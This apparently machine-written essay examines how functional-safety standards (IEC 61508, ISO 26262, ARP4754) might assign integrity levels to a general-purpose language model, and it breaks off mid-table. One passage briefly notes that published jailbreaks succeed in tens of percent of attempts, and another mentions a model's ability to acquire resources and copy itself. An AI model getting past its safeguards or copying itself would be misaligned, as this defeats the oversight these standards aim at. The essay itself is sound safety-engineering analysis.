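# Assigning integrity levels to an AI model with no defined operational context

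## What an integrity level is and what must be known to set one

An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function or component, based on the risk if it fails. From least to most strict, process plants and machinery makers use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, and aircraft makers use development assurance levels (DAL) E to A. Stricter levels require more work. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, a level D program must satisfy 26 objectives and a level A program 71. Level A tests must also show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself.

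In all of these schemes, the grade comes from analysing a known system in a known setting. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and its developer supplies it without one fixed application, so neither the system nor the setting is known. One customer may build it into a homework helper and another into software that advises nurses on doses, and the developer may never hear of either. No recognised standard yet prescribes how to assign an integrity level to such a model. Any substitute for this analysis has to supply the facts that the analysis would have relied on, and the established derivations show fairly precisely which facts those are.

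### Why software gets rigour and hardware gets a failure rate

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in a given environment. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. The wrong rate can cause harm only when the pump is connected to a patient, and the severity of the harm, or how bad it would be, depends on the drug and the patient. Risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that if the severity is a given, one reduces the risk by limiting how often the failure happens.

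How to show that a component respects such a bound depends on why it fails. Random failures occur as hardware wears out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick or a resistor will burn through, but across thousands of units these failures settle into a rate that engineers can measure. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or use, and they recur in every copy whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, which reprints an explanation by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adds that there is no wide agreement that conventional reliability analysis applies to systematic behaviour.

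Where the standards cannot prescribe a measurement, they therefore prescribe reviews, coding rules, independent checks and tests of a stated depth, with more of each as the level rises. The draft third edition of the IEC's general standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, and bases its requirements on industrial experience and judgement. It still lets a developer claim the numerical target if the work meets every requirement, so the failure probability attached to safety software is usually a target that nobody has measured.

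Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that proving the highest safety integrity level from field experience would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. They also argue that machine learning upsets the usual division between random and systematic failures. A trained classifier errs at some rate even when its code is flawless, so they would count its errors as random failures, like those of a relay. The idea is attractive, but their worked example only sorts one normally distributed measurement into "left" and "right", and they call it academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. An error rate means little unless the inputs the system will meet are specified, and those again depend on its setting.

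Reliability is also only part of safety. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, writes the risk reduction that a protective function actually achieves as

actual reduction = maximum reduction − risk from corrupt operation − risk from loss of the function

The maximum is what the function would achieve if it never failed. Even if the lights at a pedestrian crossing are perfectly reliable, people will still be killed if the lights give them too little time to cross, and building the lights more rigorously will not help. Fowler complains that parts of the rail and air traffic sectors analyse the two amounts subtracted from the maximum but neglect the maximum itself.

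### IEC 61508: from dangerous equipment to a SIL

IEC 61508 is the general standard from which many industries have derived their own. The latest published edition is the second, from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

The first step is to draw a boundary around what the standard calls the equipment under control, meaning the machine, plant or activity that poses the danger. For a pedestrian crossing, Fowler takes the equipment to be the flow of road traffic and puts the pedestrians in its environment, because the cars endanger the pedestrians. The analyst then needs to know the mix of vehicles and their flow at different hours, the width of the road, the speed limit, whether there is a school nearby, and how old and how patient the pedestrians are. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, warns against drawing the boundary too narrowly, because an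 analysis of a ship's propeller without its engine will miss hazards that arise from how the two interact. She also leaves all safety systems outside the boundary, because what they must do is not yet known.

The next step is the hazard and risk analysis, which covers every reasonably foreseeable circumstance, including faults, foreseeable misuse and malicious action. It estimates the risk from the equipment and its ordinary control system with no protection in place. The analyst compares this with the tolerable risk, which is the risk that people accept in a given context. Authorities, companies or society at large set that figure, not the standard. Lundteigen cites the offshore oil and gas industry, which often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years.

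The gap between the two risks is the work that protection has to do. For each hazardous event the analyst specifies a safety function, an action that prevents the event or limits its consequences, and gives it a share of the gap. One of Lundteigen's examples is a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once in five years, where the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The necessary reduction is

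(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

A single automatic shutdown function could supply all of the required risk reduction if it failed on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. Alternatively, a shutdown function that fails at most once in 100 demands could be combined with an independent device that fails at most once in 20, and the shutdown function would then need only SIL 2. The tank is the same in both designs, but the level required of the shutdown function depends on what other protection there is against an explosion.

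| SIL | Function needed less than once a year: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The standard calls the middle column low demand and the right-hand one high demand or continuous mode. The values in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly that many hours (8,760). A function that is needed once a year and fails one time in a thousand fails dangerously about once in nine million hours, which is close to the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in either column. An analyst needs to know how often the function will have to act to choose the right column.

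Estimating the unprotected risk can be very hard for traffic or aircraft. Fowler notes that the analyst may instead set the highest tolerable rate for the hazardous event itself. This still requires knowing how likely the event is to lead to harm.

According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted by Fowler, a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". Manufacturers sell sensors and controllers with SIL certificates, but a manufacturer can show only that a part is good enough to serve in a function of a given level. The third edition distinguishes more firmly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a part achieves. Only the required SIL is a finding about risk, and the part's manufacturer usually cannot make that finding.

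Setting an integrity level does not depend on the technology. Braband and Schäbe observe that the analyst treats the control system as a black box, which could contain a neural network. The technology does affect how to meet the level. The draft third edition applies to AI software that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, and to a second class if extra requirements in a companion document are also used. For a third class, where no adequate set of methods is known, it covers only the hardware that runs the software.

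### ISO 26262: from a driving situation to an ASIL

The automotive standard, ISO 26262, sets integrity levels by rating, without explicit calculation. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part that covers the concept phase, belongs to the second edition, which is current but listed for revision. Its procedure starts with the item definition, which describes the system or group of systems that carries out a vehicle function, including its boundary, interfaces and operating conditions. Even a supplier who develops an element out of context, without knowing its conditions of use, must write down the conditions they assume.

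Engineers then identify how the item can malfunction and pair each malfunction with a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out at night on a winding country road. Each pair is a hazardous event, which the engineers rate on three scales, assuming that the item has no safety mechanisms of its own.

Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may well not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how much time a car spends in that situation, not how many cars carry the part. By duration, E2 means under 1% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means over 10%. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and estimates whether the driver or others involved can still prevent the injury. At least 99% of them could at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

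The standard lists the ASIL for every combination in a table, which gives the same result as adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management, and a zero on any scale means no ASIL is assigned.

Suppose an engineer rates the headlight failure on the country road S3, E3 and C2. The ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. On a lit city street in slow traffic, the same failure might rate S1, E4 and C1, which add up to 6 and require no ASIL. The requirement that the lights stay on gets the higher of the two levels, so an engineer who forgets country roads will set the level too low even if they understand the lights correctly.

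### ARP4761 and ARP4754: from an aircraft function to a DAL

For civil aircraft, two SAE International documents cover this work, both revised in December 2023. ARP4761A describes safety assessment methods, and ARP4754B describes the development process, including how to assign levels. The analysis begins with the functions of the whole aircraft, such as slowing down on the ground, before anyone considers which hardware or software will perform them.

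For each function, the analysts list the failure conditions: the function is lost, works incorrectly, or activates when it shouldn't, with or without a warning to the crew. They classify each condition by its effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers, taking into account the phase of flight and adverse conditions such as weather. For example, a thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust forwards, can cause a crash if it deploys by itself in flight. Failure to deploy on a dry runway is usually far less serious, because the wheel brakes can stop the aircraft.

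The classification gives the DAL directly. The probabilities below come from the guidance that American and European regulators publish for large aeroplanes.

| Failure condition | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too burdened to fly reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B |
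| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, for reference | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The probability requirement covers random equipment failures, while the DAL covers systematic errors in development and has no probability attached. A function whose failure would be catastrophic starts at level A, regardless of how often pilots use it. The architecture can lower the required level, since ARP4754 allows two independent functions at level B in place of one at level A if both would have to fail before the aircraft was lost.

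### One robot in two buildings

McDermid and colleagues consider the same humanoid robot working in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may handle frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force it can apply and attention to the integrity of its control software. In the factory the robot mainly endangers the technicians who service it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. McDermid and colleagues do not assign integrity levels, but applying the arithmetic of IEC 61508 to invented numbers shows how much the levels can differ between the two settings.

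Suppose the robot's force limiter stops working and the arm gives one hard push before someone halts the machine. The robot runs day and night, and those responsible will tolerate one serious injury from this cause per robot in 10,000 years. In the care home, the robot is in contact with a resident 40% of the time, half of all such pushes cause serious injury, and no resident can get out of the way. The chance that a failure seriously injures someone is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. The limiter may fail at most 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or about 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which requires SIL 3.

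In the factory, a technician is within reach 2% of the time, one push in five causes serious injury, and half the technicians step clear. The chance of serious injury falls to 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002, the tolerable failure rate rises to about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, and SIL 1 is enough. The limiter is the same in both buildings and fails in the same way. The results differ only because of numbers that describe the building or the people in it, and inspecting the robot would not reveal any of them.

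Braband and Schäbe expect a nursing robot to need a safety integrity level (SIL), and a driver-assistance system normally to need none if a human can always override it. They don't say whether speech recognition software, which moves nothing itself, would need one, because that depends on what someone does with the result and whether there is a safe backup.

The three standards thus depend on much the same facts, though the facts are found in different places. Tolerable risk is the easiest to overlook. An analyst using IEC 61508 has to obtain it from outside the standard, while in the car and aircraft schemes it is already built into the tables.

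| Input | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | ARP4761A with ARP4754B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Equipment under control and its control system | The item and its interfaces | The aircraft and its systems |
| Function | A safety function for each hazardous event | What the item does for the vehicle | Functions of the whole aircraft, then of each system |
| Environment | Physical, operating, legal and maintenance conditions | Driving situation: road, speed, weather, traffic | Phase of flight, weather, state of the runway |
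| People exposed | Who is in reach of the hazard, and how often | Occupants and other road users, through severity; time spent in the situation, through exposure | Crew and passengers, through the classification |
| Chance to avoid harm | Part of the risk estimate | Controllability, C0 to C3 | The crew's ability to cope, through the classification |
| Tolerable risk | Set by an authority, company or sector | Built into the ASIL table | Built into the failure classes and their probabilities |

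## Which of these facts are missing for a general-purpose model

Suppose a developer releases a language model that anyone can build into a product, and an analyst looks for the six inputs that the standards require.

The system boundary is only partly known. The developer knows the model, its training and any filters they run around it, but the integrator, who builds the model into an application, supplies the equipment that creates the danger. In software that advises nurses on doses, the danger comes from the drug, and the developer may not know that a drug is involved. Users can also adapt the model after deployment, as McDermid and colleagues note, for example by training it further or connecting it to a store of documents.

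A general-purpose model has no defined safety function. A safety function prevents a particular hazardous event, and nobody has specified that event for the model. A developer can publish a list of tasks the model does well, but the list doesn't identify the event. It also doesn't establish what the model is supposed to do, and the car and aircraft procedures start from what the vehicle is supposed to do.

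How much the developer knows about the environment and the people exposed depends on how they distribute the model. If they run it on their own servers, they can count accounts, sample requests and see which languages people use. If they let people download it, they see none of this. Even complete records would often omit the person at risk. For example, when a nurse asks the model about a dose, the person at risk is the patient. The records also don't show whether anyone can still avoid the harm. A pharmacist may check the answer before it is used, or software may act on it within milliseconds, before anyone can intervene.

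It is not obvious who should set the level of tolerable risk for a general-purpose model. In existing schemes, a sector or its regulator usually sets it, but a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. McDermid and colleagues give the example of AI that plans ships' voyages, which in Britain would fall to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. That agency has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks outside its field.

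A developer can, however, measure how often the model fails on a set of test questions. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that if a component answers queries from the rest of a system, a hazard analysis requires knowing which queries the system will raise and whether the component answers them accurately. He says the AI components he discusses are not large language models, but the same requirement seems to apply to those models too.

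Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets one easy question in 1,000 wrong and one hard question in ten. On a test where 10% of the questions are hard, its error rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

or about 1.1%. A product that asks hard questions 1% of the time will get wrong answers 0.2% of the time, and a product that asks them 90% of the time will get wrong answers 9% of the time. If every wrong answer were a dangerous failure on demand, the lower rate would fall in the SIL 2 band and the higher one in the SIL 1 band. The developer's figure of 1.1% describes neither product.

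The same difficulty affects tests of safeguards. McDermid and colleagues observe that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, succeeded in tens of percent of attempts in published evaluations. Safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. McDermid and colleagues add that whether the gap is as large as it looks depends on how the model is used.

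### Khlaaf's case for assessing one use at a time

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model as a whole. She wrote it for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it appeared on arXiv in June 2026. Her examples, such as GPT-3 and Bard, are old, but her argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are. If anything, a more capable model has more uses and is harder to assess.

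Khlaaf's argument starts from the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a developer might specify motorways in clear weather. An assessor then knows which hazards to look for, and an operator can tell when the car has left those conditions. A general-purpose model has no such description. It has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that she calls evaluating its safety "intractable".

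She compares this with type certification in aviation, in which a regulator approves a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She argues that assuming assessors must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task would be just as contrary to safety practice. She asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, with each use described under headings such as application, users and interfaces. A risk that recurs across uses still needs assessing in each, because its source and consequences can differ.

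American aviation regulators issue type certificates for engines and propellers separately from the aircraft that will carry them, so the comparison with aviation is not entirely one-sided. But an engine has one function, and its certificate comes with operating limits, so the regulator has a defined set of conditions to test against. A language model would need a similarly defined set of conditions before engine certification could serve as a precedent.

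Khlaaf's remedy also leaves part of the risk unknown. She treats estimating likelihood as an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She adds that engineers cannot quantify these models' failures as they can those of control equipment, which makes it hard to set the tolerable risk for a given harm. Stating the use would therefore help an assessor judge how bad a failure could be, but not how often it will happen.

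### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues describe two communities that work on "AI safety" from different starting points. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, identifying the hazards of a system in its setting and tracing their causes. Developers of the most advanced models work upstream. They test what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and add safeguards if an ability reaches a set threshold.

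The abilities that upstream tests look for are not hazards or failure modes in the engineering sense. One is autonomy, which Google DeepMind's safety framework describes as a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. According to McDermid and colleagues, a model might use that ability to cause harm, to search for biological signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats. They say an engineer cannot assess the benefit or risk without knowing the application. The closest engineering concept they find is a "particular risk", a single failure with far-reaching effects, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines.

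Upstream tests may still reveal general ways a model goes wrong, for instance when its inputs differ from its training data. Someone building a self-driving car could then ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ in size or meaning, and whether the difference could put the car on an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues call such general weaknesses "deviation classes" and say the idea is speculative at this stage. A good list would help the integrator find hazards, but they would still have to supply the severity, the exposure and the tolerable risk.

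### Can a component have a level before it has a use?

Khlaaf would still allow an assessment for each use of a general-purpose model, so she doesn't conclude that assigning it an integrity level is impossible. The obvious objection to that stronger conclusion is that standards already grade parts whose final use is unknown. A company that makes pressure sensors can sell them as suitable for SIL 2 functions without knowing which refinery will buy them. ISO 26262 likewise lets a supplier develop an element out of context, using written assumptions about the vehicle.

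This reply shows that a supplier can grade a part without knowing the customer. The grade can be conditional, meaning that the part is good enough for functions up to a certain level if the buyer uses it in a certain way. But the sensor maker's grade is only a systematic capability, and someone still has to analyse the refinery to find the SIL its function requires.

The precedent also comes from parts with narrow functions. A pressure sensor measures pressure wherever someone installs it, and it can read too high, too low or not at all. Even for such parts, McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice to analyse an element out of context. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the rear. Covering all these arrangements was more complex than analysing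 one actual design.

The motor had a handful of possible arrangements, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model. The precedent therefore supports assigning a level only under stated assumptions, not a single level for every use. Even so, the conclusion that no level is possible is too strong.

### Techniques that do not carry over to learned behaviour

If an integrator does fix the use and the analysis gives SIL 3, the standard then prescribes techniques for developing and checking the software. Many of these techniques assume that engineers wrote the software's behaviour. Khlaaf names static analysis (examining code without running it), formal verification (proving mathematically that code meets its specification) and comprehensive testing. She says these do not transfer to machine-learning models and that equivalent techniques do not exist yet or are still in development.

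Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains that in machine learning the training data take the place of a written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. The report gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on the road. This goal is hard to turn into a complete specification because somebody would have to think of every case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

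Corrections to a model can also interfere with each other. Engineers usually design protective measures in conventional safety software so that they can check each one separately, but adding training data to reduce one risk in a model may change how it behaves in situations that involve another.

Tests based on the structure of the code lose much of their value for neural networks. Aviation's level A, for example, requires testing every condition in every decision in the code. Neural networks typically contain few branches because they apply much the same arithmetic to every input, so a network could meet this requirement while most of its behaviour remained unexamined.

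Some of the software techniques in IEC 61508 do carry over to AI. An annex to TR 5469 reviews each technique and considers black-box tests, stress tests and probabilistic tests applicable. Coding standards suit the program libraries that run a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself, and a formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. Conventional rigour still matters in the surrounding software. Khlaaf mentions a case where an invalid numerical value in the code led to uncontrolled acceleration.

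This obstacle is separate from the missing context. It affects even a pedestrian detector built for one model of car, and listing every use of a language model would not remove it.

### What the standards for AI offer so far

TR 5469 classifies AI along two axes. One is the technology class, which runs from I to III depending on whether suitable methods exist, and matches the three-way division in the draft third edition of IEC 61508. Parts of the same product can fall into different classes. For example, the libraries a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely Class II or III.

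The other axis is the usage level, which describes the AI's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system, where automated decisions are possible |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Serves only as a development tool, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Serves only as a development tool, for a function that cannot make automated decisions |
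| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it must act |
| D | Stays outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it |

At level D, engineers can apply existing safety concepts to any class of technology, because the separation protects the safety function. At the other levels, they can apply those concepts to Class I, need extra requirements for Class II, and have no adequate methods for Class III.

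Even after assigning a usage level, engineers still have to derive the integrity level from a hazard analysis. Both axes also assume a specific application. The same language model would be at A1 if its output could stop a machine, at B1 or B2 if a programmer used it to draft the machine's safety code, and at D if it wrote shift reports on an isolated computer.

The technology class depends on safety properties that engineers select for each application. TR 5469 works through two examples, a network that recognises pedestrians in a car's camera images and one that estimates distances for a warehouse robot. Both are A1 and Class II, and both have one job in a known setting. TR 5469 doesn't classify general-purpose models, but nobody could show, using its method, that a model without an application belongs in Class II.

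Ladkin objects that TR 5469 describes the role of AI in a system too narrowly. He reads it as describing a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. From the 1990s, NASA flew experimental aircraft in which a neural network helped turn the pilot's inputs into commands for the engines or control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, so a wrong command from it could cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

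He also complains that the report leaves "model" and "algorithm" undefined. That complaint is now somewhat weaker, because the Indian edition defines "AI model" and rewords the passage he quotes to refer to a model and its parameters. His objection about control is stronger. According to a note in the same edition, its diagram of an AI system omits the feedback loops of systems that change the real world. The objection presumably also applies to a language model that operates tools and reacts to the results.

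TR 5469 contains only guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. The German standards body lists part 1 as a project for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so the hazard analysis would still come from those standards. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

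ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets no detailed requirements for AI in cars, on the grounds that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. It asks each project to build its own argument that the AI elements are safe. The scope clause, published by the British standards body BSI, restricts the document to series-production road vehicles and excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle. If a car consulted a language model on a remote server, the document would cover the interaction, but it would be only a reference for developing the model, and only where no guidance for that field existed. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as a model that writes code for the car.

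Hazard and risk analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 as well. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle carry it out and pass the resulting safety requirements to whoever develops the AI. The developer of a general-purpose model may have nobody to provide those requirements before release.

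## Stating assumed uses and handing them to the integrator

A developer who has nobody to provide safety requirements can assume some, as car suppliers do for an element out of context. Typical examples are microcontrollers and the software that handles messages between a car's computers.

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* why such an element can never be a whole item as ISO 26262 defines it. An item carries out a whole vehicle function, so it includes at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves something). The supplier of a single part therefore has no hazard analysis to work from and must assume what its results would be.

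### From an assumed goal to a safety manual

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, analyses a steering column lock that must not engage while the car is moving. Suppose a supplier wants to sell only the software that reads the car's speed from its internal network. Without knowing who will buy it, the supplier assumes that a carmaker will use the software to decide when the column may lock. The supplier also assumes a safety goal, that the column never locks in a moving car, and an integrity level of ASIL D, as in ZVEI's example.

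Given this goal, the supplier requires that their own software report a speed of zero only if the incoming message has passed a check for corrupted or missing data. This check isn't enough by itself, because a faulty sensor can send the wrong speed in an intact message. The signal must therefore already meet ASIL D when it arrives. The supplier has no control over the sensor, so this condition becomes an assumption of use.

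The supplier then develops and tests the software to ASIL D and collects the evidence. They also write a safety manual with the assumed requirements, the assumptions of use and installation instructions.

The integrator analyses the hazards of the actual car, derives its safety requirements and compares these with the ones the supplier assumed. They must also confirm every assumption of use and either follow the manual or justify each departure from it. According to ZVEI, if something doesn't match, either the integrator adds further safety measures or the element is unsuitable. The integrator remains responsible for any safety requirement that the element doesn't cover. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily miss work assigned to them, such as tests prescribed in the manual.

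Much of this work consists of keeping lists. Eclipse S-CORE's *Assumptions of Use*, a draft from an open-source project building a software platform for vehicles, marks which restrictions in the QNX operating system's safety manuals don't apply. The project also imposes conditions on its own users. For example, its *SW Platform Assumptions* requires integrators to report the bugs they find to the project and to the supplier of the external software.

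Šljivo and colleagues treat each of the supplier's promises as a contract in which the element guarantees some behaviour if certain assumptions hold. Strong contracts must hold wherever the element is used, while weak contracts apply only in some settings. Their example is a component that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position, and they reuse it in two different machines. An algorithm's accuracy may depend on the machine's physical properties, so a promise about accuracy would belong in a weak contract.

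They also describe missing assumptions, which are harder to catch than broken ones. One component may guarantee its timing only for a certain compiler configuration, while a related component makes a timing guarantee that doesn't mention the compiler. An integrator could then satisfy every stated assumption and still end up with an unsafe system, because the second guarantee omits a relevant condition.

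### The same method in factories, railways and aircraft

IEC 61508 grades a ready-made part by its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses confidence that the part is free enough of systematic faults for the SIL with the same number. It applies only to a stated function, and only if the integrator follows the part's safety manual. An SC 2 part can serve in a SIL 2 function but ordinarily not in a SIL 3 function. However, the standard lets an integrator treat two SC 2 parts together as SC 3 if they are sufficiently independent and the function fails only when both are faulty. Two copies of the same program would not qualify, because any fault in one is also in the other.

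Railway signalling engineers split the safety argument between documents. Under the European standard EN 50129, a generic product safety case covers a product regardless of where it will be installed, a generic application safety case covers a type of use, and a specific application safety case covers one installation. The maker of an axle counter, which counts wheels in and out to establish that a stretch of track is empty, can reuse one generic product case for every customer. That case lists safety-related application conditions, such as those on installation and maintenance. The engineers who write the next case must show that their design meets each condition or pass the condition on to the railway's operator.

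The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 20-148, issued in 2004, lets a developer carry credit for a reusable software component from one project to the next. For each objective of the aviation software standard, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, and the integrator must complete the rest. The regulator first accepts the component within a certification project, so someone has examined it in at least one real setting.

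In all these schemes, the supplier's level is an upper limit on permitted use and is valid only while the assumptions hold. The level must also apply to a finished product. AUTOSAR, a consortium that defines a common software architecture for cars, says it cannot assign an ASIL to its platform's requirements because it provides only an architecture, descriptions of functional blocks and a proof-of-concept implementation. A company that builds a component to that architecture can assume an ASIL for it, and ZVEI lists AUTOSAR components among typical elements out of context.

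### Linux in cars

Most elements out of context have narrow functions, but suppliers have now applied the method to Linux, an operating system used on devices from phones to supercomputers. In May 2025 the software company Red Hat announced that its In-Vehicle Operating System, a version of Linux for cars, had been certified by exida as a safety element out of context at ASIL B. Jonathan Moore, director of advanced systems at exida, said the first release met exida's standard for certification to ISO 26262 at that level. exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) had reported an earlier step in January, the certification of the subsystems that let safety-critical and ordinary software share a computer.

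The thousands of people who wrote Linux did not follow ISO 26262. Red Hat therefore used the software part of that standard as a framework for assessing existing code, and limited the certificate to selected parts of the system. These include memory management, program scheduling, file systems and a subset of the standard programming library. Ordinary software, such as entertainment apps, runs in a separate partition. Red Hat's engineers tested the separation by sending many unusual inputs to every system call that ordinary software can make. They also checked whether safety-critical programs still responded on time while the ordinary partition was under heavy load.

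The published conditions for using the system include the following:

- The safety scope covers named hardware. In the 2025 product description this is one Renesas chip, the R-Car S4, although the system also runs on a Qualcomm chip.
- Carmakers must install Red Hat's signed packages and may not compile the system from source.
- Safety-critical programs may call only the certified interfaces, and engineers must build them with a qualified compiler.
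- Only validated packages may run in the safety-critical partitions.
- Partners who add their own drivers to the core of the system must certify them to ASIL B or higher.
- The hardware must supply memory protection, timers and privilege levels, and a separate ASIL B watchdog device acts as a last safeguard.

Customers receive the assumptions of use in a safety guidance document. An integrator can verify most of the conditions above by inspecting the car's hardware and software. The supplier can permit more uses as it gathers more evidence. In October 2026, Red Hat (2026) announced work with Ferrous Systems on safety-qualified Rust, a programming language, for the same system.

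Other suppliers draw the boundary differently. The talk *NVIDIA Approach for Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux* presents Linux as an element out of context, with an assumed architecture and assumed safety uses. Elektrobit leaves Linux largely unmodified and uses an external monitor to intercept and validate what the Linux core does. Armbruster (2024), in *A discussion on misconceptions with Linux and functional safety*, writes that the assessor TÜV Nord certified Elektrobit's product as suitable for functions "up to" SIL 2 or ASIL B. A footnote in Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications* mentions only a "positive technical assessment feasibility report", which sounds weaker. An integrator would be wise to ask for the assessor's report before relying on either phrase.

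The Linux case shows that software with a very wide range of uses can have an integrity level, although exida certified only part of what Linux can do. Red Hat could select functions with a clear specification, such as keeping one program out of another's memory, and isolate the rest. A language model is much harder to divide this way because it uses the same weights, the numbers that training produces, to answer questions about both train times and drug doses.

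ISO 26262 also requires integrators to deal with unneeded functions of a reused element, for example by making sure they stay inactive. ZVEI suggests checking that the application calls only the intended interface functions. A language model has no separate medical-advice function that an integrator could leave uncalled. The integrator can instead restrict the text that goes in and what happens to the text that comes out, so limiting the model's use depends largely on assumptions about the interface.

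### Weights, release or application

The example below, which is invented, applies the same method to a general-purpose model. The developer first has to decide what they are grading.

Weights alone are a poor choice because they behave differently under different instructions and settings, and anyone who downloads them can train them further. A finished application is also a poor choice because its use is known, so an analyst can derive its required integrity level in the ordinary way without assuming anything.

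The best candidate is a release, meaning a numbered version of the weights together with fixed instructions, settings and filters. A developer can test this exact combination, and an integrator can tell whether they have received it. How much the filters count towards the level depends on the evidence that they work.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. Even if a model contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, harm still requires a person who wants to make one and has the means. This supports treating the release as an element and looking for hazards in the larger system around it. The release can still contribute to harm, just as a pressure sensor can in a refinery that relies on it.

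### Eight sample assumptions

Suppose a developer assumes that hospital staff will use a model release to look up the hospital's own written procedures. The developer also assumes a safety goal, that no patient gets a wrong dose because of an answer, and assumes SIL 1 for this function. From these assumptions, the developer derives a requirement that any dose in an answer must match the written procedure. A language model may not be able to meet even SIL 1, but that is a separate problem.

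The developer could describe the conditions of use by working through Khlaaf's five categories for an operational design domain: application, users and other people involved, vector, protected characteristics, and assets. "Vector" covers the routes by which harm can enter or spread, including training data, interfaces and monitoring. Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every category even if they see no risk in it, so the list can help the developer find assumptions that nobody has thought to write down. The assumptions below are invented.

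| Category | Assumption | Can the integrator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The product quotes written procedures and does not calculate doses | Yes for the design, partly for what staff ask it to do |
| Users | Only the hospital's nurses and pharmacists can log in | Yes, through access controls |
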